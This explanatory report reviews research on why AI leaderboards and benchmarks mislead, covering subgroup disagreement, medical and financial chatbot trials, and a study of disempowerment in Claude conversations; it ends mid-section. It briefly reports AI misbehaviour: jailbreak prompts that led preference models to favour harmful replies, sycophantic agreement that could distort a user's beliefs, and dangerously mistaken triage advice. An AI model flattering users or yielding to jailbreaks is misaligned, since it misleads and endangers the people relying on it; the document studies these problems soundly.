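Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the better model a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. With only two models, these are the scores whose difference reproduces each model's share of the vote. If model A won 60% of the votes, its lead is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

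*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arena applies the formula. The site shows a pair of models more often when votes on it would reduce the uncertainty in the scores, then weights the votes so that these pairs do not dominate the ranking. On its chess-style scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so A's lead of 0.41 would appear as about 70 points.

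The formula doesn't account for who cast each vote. A 60–40 split between models A and B could mean that every user chooses A 60% of the time, or that 60% of users always choose A and 40% always choose B. The score is the same in both cases, but in the second, A is the wrong model for 40% of users.

### A majority with a weak preference

Suppose two groups of users get different amounts of value from the two models.

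| | Share of users | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Second group | 40% | 0 | 5 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 2.0 |

If everyone votes for the model they value more, A wins 60% of the votes and ranks first, even though B's average value is more than three times as high as A's. As in the earlier example of 1,000 users, the win rate does not measure how much each person gains or loses. B has the higher average whenever the second group values it at more than 1.5.

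*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic version. A company uses its customers' preferences to train a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

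Collecting more votes would not necessarily help. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method based only on such votes can always rank the options by average value, even with unlimited data. The ranking is correct if differences between users add the same kind of random variation to the value of every option. That condition fails in the table, where users differ much more about B than about A.

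Votes do carry some information about strength of preference if people sometimes vote against the model they prefer. Suppose each user follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the values in the table as scores. A person in the first group would choose A 73% of the time, and a person in the second would choose B 99.3% of the time. If each person voted once, A would get 44% of the votes and lose.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) argues that ranking models by average value requires the same user to compare the same models on the same task more than once. Even then, very strong preferences are hard to tell apart. A person who valued model B at 7 instead of 5 would choose it 99.9% of the time instead of 99.3%, and detecting that difference could take hundreds of votes from that person.

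An average also requires values that are comparable between people, and as with life-satisfaction scores, one person's 5 may mean no more than another's 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A majority vote may therefore be a reasonable way to choose a model, but a developer who uses it should not claim that the winner does the most good.

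### The Borda count

With more than two options, how two of them rank relative to each other can depend on which others are included. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied preference models trained with the Bradley-Terry formula on people's votes, without data on how those people differ. They proved that such a model ranks options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the vote against the others. The proof assumes unlimited votes, with every pair compared equally often.

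Suppose 60% of voters rank three models A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Vote share against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Model C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B comes first, although a majority prefers A to each of its rivals. If C, which nobody puts first, were removed, A would lead again. This effect of adding or removing a model matters on a leaderboard because companies often enter several versions of the same model. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an exact copy can change a Bradley-Terry ranking.

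B may well be the better choice here, since nobody puts it last. But the Borda count rewards tactical voting. If A's supporters pretended to like B least, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

### Evidence that groups disagree

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They found that most decisive votes cancelled out, with a vote for one model in a pair offsetting a vote for the other. They put the share at nearly two-thirds in one place and 72% in another. Neither figure shows that groups disagree, because voters who were all alike but inconsistent could produce the same result. For example, 72% of all votes would cancel if one model in every pair won 64% of the votes.

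They also report that only 50 points separated the first and fiftieth models on Arena's website in May 2026. They calculate that this gives the first model a 53% chance of beating the fiftieth, although the standard formula gives 57%. Either way, a user choosing between models near the top learns little from their ranks.

Moondra and colleagues' comparison of languages is better evidence of disagreement. When they ranked the models separately for each language family, the five overall leaders each moved by 5 to 14 places on average. xAI's Grok-4 came last for the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. But they included groups with as few as 50 votes, far too few to rank 52 models, so chance may explain some of the largest moves. They also tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to produce it, which makes rankings for small groups look more accurate than they are.

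Khalaf and colleagues looked for pairs of models where groups of users writing in different languages preferred different models. For the five most divisive pairs, two different groups picked at random, with larger groups more likely to be picked, would favour different models 42–47% of the time. Most of these disagreements were between people writing in English and people writing in languages such as Chinese, Polish or Russian.

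Differences between languages may reflect a model's ability rather than users' tastes. If a model writes bad Polish, its developer can improve the Polish without making the English worse. No single default, however, will suit both a group that wants short answers and one that wants long ones.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active Arena users. With the Bradley-Terry formula, the average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.043, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With a chess-style rating method, about 30% of users had correlations of at least 0.5. Since the choice of method made such a difference, many of the individual rankings were probably too noisy to trust, so the low average isn't good evidence that the leaderboard is useless to individuals.

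### HUMAINE

Arena's voters are volunteers, and its public data don't show who they are. The French government runs a similar site, and *compar:IA* (2026), which describes it, warns that its ranking also depends on who chooses to take part. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study designed to avoid this problem, in which 23,404 paid participants in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. The three researchers work at Prolific, a company that recruits people for research.

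The researchers recruited people from 22 groups, each defined by country and either age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant picked a topic and chatted with two unnamed models at once, sending both the same messages. After at least three messages, the participant chose the better model or called a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities, such as communication style.

To analyse the votes, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry formula to account for ties and the voter's traits. Each model has a general score plus an adjustment for each age group, ethnicity and political affiliation. A vote from a young Hispanic Democrat therefore helps estimate three adjustments. The researchers then weighted the groups to match the census.

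Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The researchers measured how far each model's rank within a group was from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places across age groups, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

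A shift of 2.8 places can reflect a small difference in quality, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. The data were also fairly sparse. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about five to seven for each of the 378 possible pairs of the 28 models. But sparse data would add random movement to the ranks for all three traits, so it doesn't easily explain why the shift for age was about twice as large as the others. Age probably matters more than ethnicity or politics in these two countries, though the study did not cover education, income or sex.

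Participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on "trust, ethics and safety", compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Most people probably saw nothing in a short chat about cooking or sport that would let them judge a model's safety. A high overall rank is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats someone in a crisis, even if the sample represents the population perfectly.

### Four ways to average

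Once a developer has results for separate groups, it still has to decide how to combine them. Suppose 900 English speakers and 100 Polish speakers rate two models from 0 to 10. Every English speaker gives model X an 8, and every Polish speaker gives it a 4. Model Y gets a 7 from every Polish speaker and an 8 from 850 of the English speakers, but a 0 from the other 50.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
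| Average over observations | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Average over groups | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| Worst-group score | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Averaging over observations counts each rating once, so English speakers have nine times the influence of Polish speakers. This is the right way to estimate a typical user's experience if the sample resembles the users. Averaging over groups takes the mean for each language, then gives both languages equal weight. The worst-group score is a model's score in the subgroup where it does worst. The last row averages the ratings of the 50 least satisfied people, regardless of group.

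A company that judged by the worst group's average would choose Y and miss the 50 English speakers at 0, because the other 850 keep the English average high. If it looked only at the worst 5%, it would choose X, which serves all the Polish speakers poorly. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, conclude that no averaging rule is right for every purpose and that developers should choose one based on what they want to claim.

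They also point out that an equally weighted average depends on the choice of groups. If the developer split the Polish speakers into two age groups, X's average over groups would fall from 6.0 to 5.3 without anyone's experience changing.

Errors can also cancel between groups. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a model that predicts people's opinions. In one group 80% choose an option, and in another group of the same size 20% do. If the model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second, it is badly wrong about both, but its overall prediction of 50% is right.

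Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average of the worst outcomes. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied it to 11 models' replies to 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three language models scored each reply from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, unethical content and unreliable information. The researchers converted each score, h, to −ln(1 − h), which makes severe harm count for much more (0.5 becomes 0.7, while 0.9 becomes 2.3), and added the four results. The table shows five of the models.

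| Model | Average over all prompts | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 |

In Abhishek and colleagues' results, ranking all 11 models by their worst 5% of replies gives the same order as ranking them by their average, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places. This only weakly supports their argument that averages conceal the worst behaviour. The worst-5% measure does show how bad the worst replies are, so a hospital could use it to rule out any model above a chosen limit.

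The worst 5% here also refers to prompts rather than users, so if the same few users send most of the prompts that go badly, they are much worse off than these figures indicate. Refusing to answer can also lower a model's score, because the researchers did not measure whether replies were useful.

### Choosing several models

A leaderboard does not have to produce a single winner. In the 60/40 example, a company that offered both models and let people choose would achieve an average value of 2.6, compared with 0.6 for A alone and 2.0 for B alone.

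The top of an ordinary leaderboard may contain no model that suits a large share of users. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. In a second population, opinions are more mixed, but the vote between any two models splits the same way as in the first. Both populations therefore produce the ranking a, b, c, d, e, f. The top three include every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

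Under a proposed test called local stability, a list of the top k models fails if more than 1/k of users prefer the same omitted model to every model on the list. In the first population, the top three list of a, b and c fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three. Putting f in the top three would fix this.

The method for building fairer lists doesn't require anyone to record users' traits, but each user has to make many comparisons. Its mathematical guarantee is also weak. For a list of k models, the share of users who prefer an excluded model is limited to about 16/k, which is 160% for a top ten and so guarantees nothing. In tests based on Arena data, the method did much better than this. But a top-ten list can pass the fairness test while ignoring any group smaller than a tenth of users, and the people at risk from sycophancy may be a far smaller group than that.

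Maximal lotteries are another way to select several models. A lottery gives each model a probability, and a maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that a model drawn at random gets at least half the votes, on average, against any rival. If one model beats all the others, its probability is 100%. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, each has a probability of one third. Bradley-Terry scores can't represent such a cycle. Adding a copy of a model doesn't change its rivals' probabilities, because the copies share the original's probability.

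Like the Bradley-Terry formula, a maximal lottery uses only votes, so in the 60/40 example it would choose A every time. Khalaf and colleagues found a similar problem in Arena's data, where the maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though that model did poorly with some language groups. They devised a "robust lottery" that maximises the win rate in the worst-off group. This lottery divided the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models, including DeepSeek R1. On votes set aside for testing, win rates rose in the worst-served groups and fell modestly in the best-served ones.

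In the 60/40 example, a robust lottery would pick A and B with equal probability. Users would get an average value of 1.3, half of what they would get by choosing for themselves. A lottery is therefore more useful for deciding which models to offer than for assigning users to them. Computing it also requires knowing which group each voter belongs to.

### Small groups and unrecorded traits

Breaking scores down by group requires enough people in each group. Suppose half of a group approves of a model. In a sample of 50, the standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. In a sample of 5,000, it is about 0.7 points. If a company tests two versions of a model on 50 people each, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so the company could easily miss a real fall in approval from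 50% to 40%.

Small samples also cause false alarms, especially with worst-group scores. If a company surveys 20 groups of 50 people and the true approval rate is 50% in every group, the lowest result will be about 37% on average. That figure alone would wrongly suggest that one group is neglected. Wu and Bodhwani recommend publishing the size of each group and the uncertainty in its score alongside the overall result.

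Groups shrink quickly as traits are combined. HUMAINE's three age groups, four ethnic groups and three political affiliations in the United States make 36 combinations. If three unrelated traits each apply to 10% of people, 0.1% of people have all three, which would be about 23 of HUMAINE's participants. The standard error for a group of that size is about 10 points.

HUMAINE's formula avoids this by adding up separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. This makes good use of limited data, but it can't reveal a problem that affects only people with a particular combination of traits. For example, it would miss older Hispanic users having trouble with a model that suited both older people and Hispanic people in general.

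The people a model harms may also have no recorded trait in common. The 50 English speakers at 0 in the earlier example might all have been recently bereaved, or have asked about the same rare illness. Dividing users by age or ethnicity would spread these 50 across groups in which most people were satisfied.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a way to detect disagreement without knowing its cause. Their preference model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and a wide range suggests that people judged the answer differently. They trained it on data from Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half, without labeling which criterion each comparison used.

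The researchers then tested jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a chatbot's safeguards. An ordinary preference model trained on the same mixed data scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. One version of the researchers' model did so for 13% when they scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range. That version judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

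This is promising, but the researchers knew in advance that the data mixed two conflicting goals. With real users, a wide range could reflect harm, a difference in taste or a confusing question, and someone would have to read the answers to find out which.

### How often developers publish subgroup results

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined the reports that developers published with 186 model releases. For 121 releases (65%), the reports contained nothing about whether the model performed differently for different groups. Some of the rest mentioned this only vaguely, so fewer than 35% had usable results. The researchers collected the reports between July and October 2025, so the study does not cover this year's models.

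The researchers scored the detail of each report from 0 (no information) to 3 (enough to understand the test properly). The average score for detail on performance differences between groups was 2.0 for the Canadian company Cohere, 1.3 for Google, 1.2 for OpenAI, 0.7 for Anthropic and 0 for xAI. Across all seven social issues in the study, which also included privacy and environmental costs, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The comparison favors outside evaluations because the researchers searched for outside work on these issues but scored developers' reports even when the reports did not mention the issues.

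A missing result does not prove that a developer never ran the test. The researchers also interviewed representatives of companies and non-profit developers. One at a for-profit company said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". By that account, a group too small to affect sales would get its own score only if the law required one.

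## Medical and financial advice: test scores against results for real users

Leaderboard votes measure which answer people preferred, not whether it helped them. The difference can be serious for health questions. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients, cites a poll by the health research group KFF in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

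Chatbots do very well on medical exams, where somebody else has already described the patient. A person with a bad headache has to describe it themselves, make sense of the chatbot's reply and decide what to do.

### The Oxford trial

In 2024, a team led from the University of Oxford tested chatbots on that whole sequence. The team gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to respond as if the symptoms were their own. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, appeared in Nature Medicine in 2026. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Andrew Bean, the lead author, also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

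Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with causes ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They agreed on the best of five actions for each: self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each scenario also included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

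The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants chose an action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers collected 600 responses per group and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

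| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the best action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

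According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, the control group, which did not use a chatbot, named a relevant condition in 47% of cases. People who used a chatbot did worse and were also less likely to name the most serious possibilities.

No chatbot group chose the right action significantly more or less often than the control group. About 43% of all responses were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models' own recommendations were part of the problem, because a participant who always took the action a model recommended on its own would have been right only 56% of the time.

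In a survey after the task, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes. A company that judged GPT-4o by these survey answers would have missed that those users named fewer relevant conditions than the control group did.

### Where the right answers got lost

With GPT-4o, the success rate fell by 29 percentage points when a participant, instead of the researchers, described the case. It fell by at least another 31 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

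To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to consider.

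The models made mistakes too. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of the bleed around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Their messages were very similar, but only one participant mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. In another conversation, a model gave a British participant part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

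The second loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models' responses included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final answers included an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The scoring may exaggerate the total loss. It counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list and did not penalize wrong guesses, so a longer answer had more chances to be correct. A model answering alone may well have listed more conditions than a person would bother to type.

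Doctors ask questions to narrow the gap between a patient's vague account and a description they can use. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap." It cites an older study in which doctors diagnosed 80 new outpatients from the referral letter and the patient's history, and 66 of those diagnoses matched the final one.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients failed to predict it

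Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. On some topics they scored above 80%, while fewer than 20% of participants using the same model got the matching scenario right.

Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' results, so a better exam score didn't reliably mean better results for users. Developers therefore can't allow for the gap by subtracting a fixed amount, such as 40 points, from a model's score. The person who writes an exam question has already picked out the important symptoms, and a multiple-choice exam includes the correct diagnosis among the options, so the exam leaves out both steps at which participants lost the most.

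Simulated patients, which seem a more realistic substitute and cost far less than recruiting people, did much better than people on both tasks. Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models. Across 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best action 57.3% of the time.

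The simulated patients were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing an action, real participants scored only 2 or 3 points higher. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. These estimates are imprecise because each rests on ten scenarios, but a developer could not have used the simulations to identify which cases would give people trouble.

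A likely reason is that GPT-4o has information about which symptoms doctors care about, even when it is instructed to act as if it doesn't. It also had the full scenario and the same instructions every time, whereas people differ in what they notice and how they write. In a statement from the Oxford Internet Institute, Adam Mahdi, a senior author of the trial, called for tests with real users and compared them to the clinical trials required for new medicines.

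### Newer models

The three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and newer ones may produce better questions or clearer explanations. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models, so there is no good evidence that the gap has closed.

The closest match is a trial at Huazhong University of Science and Technology that compares a chatbot with an ordinary internet search. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists it as completed. According to an entry on Syfrah, participants in the chatbot group answer each question unaided, then again after using one of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The results should therefore show whether using a chatbot improves people's first answers or leads them to abandon correct ones.

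Researchers at Google have tested whether a chatbot can reduce the first loss by interviewing the user. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users with symptoms of their own to one of five chatbots built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked for more information. An answer counted as accurate if the chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses included the one the user reported getting from a doctor or other provider.

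Accuracy was 27.6% higher on average with the four interviewing chatbots. The two that covered the standard questions doctors learn to ask were right in a combined 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the two that made up their own questions. This difference could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that users convey more when the chatbot leads the interview. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbots' lists, not what users concluded from them, so the second loss, between the chatbot's answer and the user's conclusion, could be just as large. Fewer than one in ten participants reported a diagnosis, and some of those had received it before the conversation, which may have helped them describe their symptoms. The study also had no comparison group without AI.

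Tests without users can also make a product look worse than it is. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers gave OpenAI's health chatbot 60 written cases and compared its advice on how urgently to seek care with doctors' answers. The chatbot recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that this figure comes from just four cases, each in 16 variants, and that the chatbot underestimated the urgency in 33 of the 64. The four cases covered only two illnesses, severe asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, so the percentage is weak evidence about emergencies in general.

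### Written scenarios and real illness

Participants in the Oxford trial read about conditions they didn't have, earned £2.25 and lost nothing by being wrong. This artificial setting could have made their results either worse or better than those of real patients. Someone in real pain might write more, answer questions the scenario doesn't cover and take a warning more seriously, but they might also panic or overlook an important symptom that the scenario stated.

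Written scenarios certainly inflate the scores of models working alone. They contain every important fact, and few patients could supply all of them unprompted, so users could not realistically expect 94.9% from any chatbot of that generation. The comparison with the control group is more reliable because both groups had the same scenarios and the same pay. It could still be biased if, for example, people who aren't ill put less effort into a conversation than into a web search.

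*Symptom checkers* (Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues, 2026) argues that scenarios are not enough. It calls for researchers to recruit people in advance and have them record their symptoms, and the care they use, as illnesses occur. Such a study would have to be very large to cover emergencies. If one episode in 1,000 were an emergency, 10,000 episodes would include only about ten. Scenarios let researchers test advice about a brain bleed on hundreds of people without putting anyone at risk, so both kinds of study are useful.

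Two recent studies of real patients show how hard it can be to tell whether a chatbot helped. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) included 802 US adults who said they wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and others used a structured version that gathered background, explained what to expect and helped them choose questions for the doctor. In surveys, 73.8% of those who used the structured version felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the others. Doctors who read a sample of the conversations rated 67.2% of those with the structured version comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of those with the ordinary chatbot.

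Both groups of raters preferred the structured version, but their ratings of individual conversations were not significantly correlated. Tan and colleagues tested only for a correlation stronger than 0.30, so a weaker one could exist. Still, how prepared a patient felt was a poor guide to what a doctor thought of the preparation. Neither rating measures whether the appointment went better, and patients answered the follow-up survey two weeks later for only 95 of the 866 conversations.

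Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, measured what happened at the appointment. In a month-long experiment that began in June 2025 at a large Chinese hospital, they offered patients a chatbot before a random half of the appointments booked online with 117 doctors. Patients used it before 17% of the visits where it was offered. Across all of those visits, whether or not patients used it, the share that ended in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from 23%. If the whole effect came from visits where patients used the chatbot, the share of those visits that ended in a prescription fell by about 27 points (4.6 ÷ 0.17).

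The changes matched the chatbot's advice. It attached warnings to most mentions of medicines, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Doctors reported that patients who might have used the chatbot described their symptoms more clearly. Patients with access to it were less satisfied with their visits and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. Only 13% of the patients surveyed responded, so the survey results are less certain than the hospital records.

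Patients may have been less satisfied because their care was worse, or because they had begun to question prescriptions they didn't need. Chen and colleagues leave open whether patients were better off overall, because some of the missing prescriptions may have been appropriate and some of the extra tests unnecessary. Even a large experiment with real patients and reliable outcome measures can't answer that question unless someone also judges which treatments each patient needed.

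### The same advice for different people

Medical advice can be sound in general but dangerous for the person who asked. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu et al., 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that recommends a moderate cut in calories and regular exercise to someone who wants to get in shape for a big event. That is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner, but not for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. Financial advice has the same problem. Investing spare cash in shares may suit someone with a secure job and savings, but it could ruin someone who earns $35,000 a year and owes $15,000 on credit cards.

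The researchers put 48 questions, half about health and half about money, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients, and the researchers kept 72 profiles, divided equally between low, medium and high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

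OpenAI's model o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for particular clients. The ratings reflected how likely and severe any harm would be, and whether the answer included adequate safeguards. A score of 5 means safe, 4 moderately safe and 3 somewhat unsafe.

| | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
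| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Money, GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Money, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Money, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

The answers were the same in every column, so the drop from about 5 to about 3 comes entirely from the information o3 had about the user. Averaging over the profiles would hide the drop again. GPT-5's three scores for health advice average 4.3, which looks acceptable even though the score for a third of the imaginary clients is 3.0. The models' ranking barely changes between columns, so a developer could use ratings without profiles to choose between these three models, but not to decide whether any of them is safe for vulnerable people.

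To test whether users could solve the problem themselves by mentioning their circumstances, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question and collected new answers. The facts were either those that professionals considered most relevant to safety or those that regular chatbot users, 100 for each of the eight themes, said they would be most likely to mention. With the added facts, scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point lower than the ratings made without a profile.

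The results did not differ significantly by who had chosen the facts, because the two lists mostly agreed. On health questions, an average of 4.5 of the top five facts were the same. This is encouraging if people really mention these facts, but the users were predicting their own behaviour. In the Oxford trial, many participants left out important symptoms even though they had them in writing.

The study's main weakness is that an AI model, o3, rated the answers, and nobody checked its scores against those of human experts. It may have given lower scores to answers for troubled profiles regardless of the advice. Giving the chatbots the entire profile of 14 facts would have helped test this. If scores for vulnerable clients had then returned to 5, the original answers had probably scored lower because they were too general. If scores had stayed near 4, either the chatbots could not use the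 information or o3 was biased against such profiles.

There were also only three profiles for each level of vulnerability in each theme. Every test consisted of one question and one answer, so the chatbots could not ask about the client's situation first, as a good adviser would. Most importantly, nobody acted on the advice, so the evidence on financial advice contains no results for real people and is weaker than the medical evidence.

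### Harms that need a knowledgeable rater

Information about a user helps raters only if they recognise what could hurt that person. *DisaBench* includes a question about how a blind person can cook an egg, and one answer included touching the hot pan to check whether the egg was done. In another question, someone who felt unsafe leaving home wanted a list of everything that could go wrong. A long, accurate list might look helpful to most raters, but it could worsen the fear of a person with agoraphobia.

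All four annotators had experience of disability, and two of them labelled each of the 525 answers as harmful or safe. After a fifth rater settled the disagreements, 23.6% of the answers counted as harmful. Even among ordinary questions, which were not meant to provoke harmful answers, 13.9% led to one. One automated filter flagged only 1% of the harmful answers, and another flagged 2%. This is unsurprising, since the filters look for things like threats and hate speech, but a developer who relied on them would have concluded there was almost no problem.

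The evidence that human raters without experience of disability also miss these harms is weaker. It comes from the fifth rater, an expert in testing AI models who had no such experience and called 86 of the 143 disputed answers safe. But that rater saw only answers on which two people with experience of disability had already disagreed, so calling one safe was not necessarily a mistake. A fair test would have people with and without experience of disability label the same random sample of answers.

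The annotators often disagreed, and their agreement on answers that might express pity was barely better than chance. They also tended to rate harm highest on the kinds of question closest to their own disability, so a different panel might have found different rates. None of the researchers was deaf or hard of hearing. They relied on workshops and earlier research to understand harms to deaf users, and may have missed some.

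## Rare but serious risks in Claude conversations, and how users rated them

A harm that occurs in one conversation in a thousand would rarely turn up in a trial with a few hundred participants. A company could look for it in its records of real conversations, but there are too many for people to read, and users expect privacy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to read 1.5 million Claude conversations, chosen at random from one week of consumer use in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

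### Three kinds of disempowerment potential

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered if their beliefs about a situation are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could lead to any of these.

Anthropic gives the example of a user with relationship trouble who asks Claude whether their partner is manipulative. If Claude agrees without question, the conversation has reality distortion potential, because the user may form a false belief. It has value judgment distortion potential if the user hands moral judgments to Claude, for instance by letting it decide that protecting themselves matters more than talking things through. It has action distortion potential if the user largely delegates personal decisions or actions to Claude, for instance by having it write an angry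 message to send unchanged.

A conversation with the potential to disempower a user may not harm them. The partner may really be manipulative, and the angry message may be what the user wanted to say. Sharma and colleagues compare this to visiting a doctor. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness, which creates the potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor uses that position in the patient's interest.

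The researchers therefore looked separately for signs of actual harm, which they call actualized disempowerment. They looked for evidence within the same conversation that a user had adopted a false belief, often acting on it, or had done something and regretted it. They give "I should have listened to my own intuition" as a typical expression of regret.

### What the classifier found

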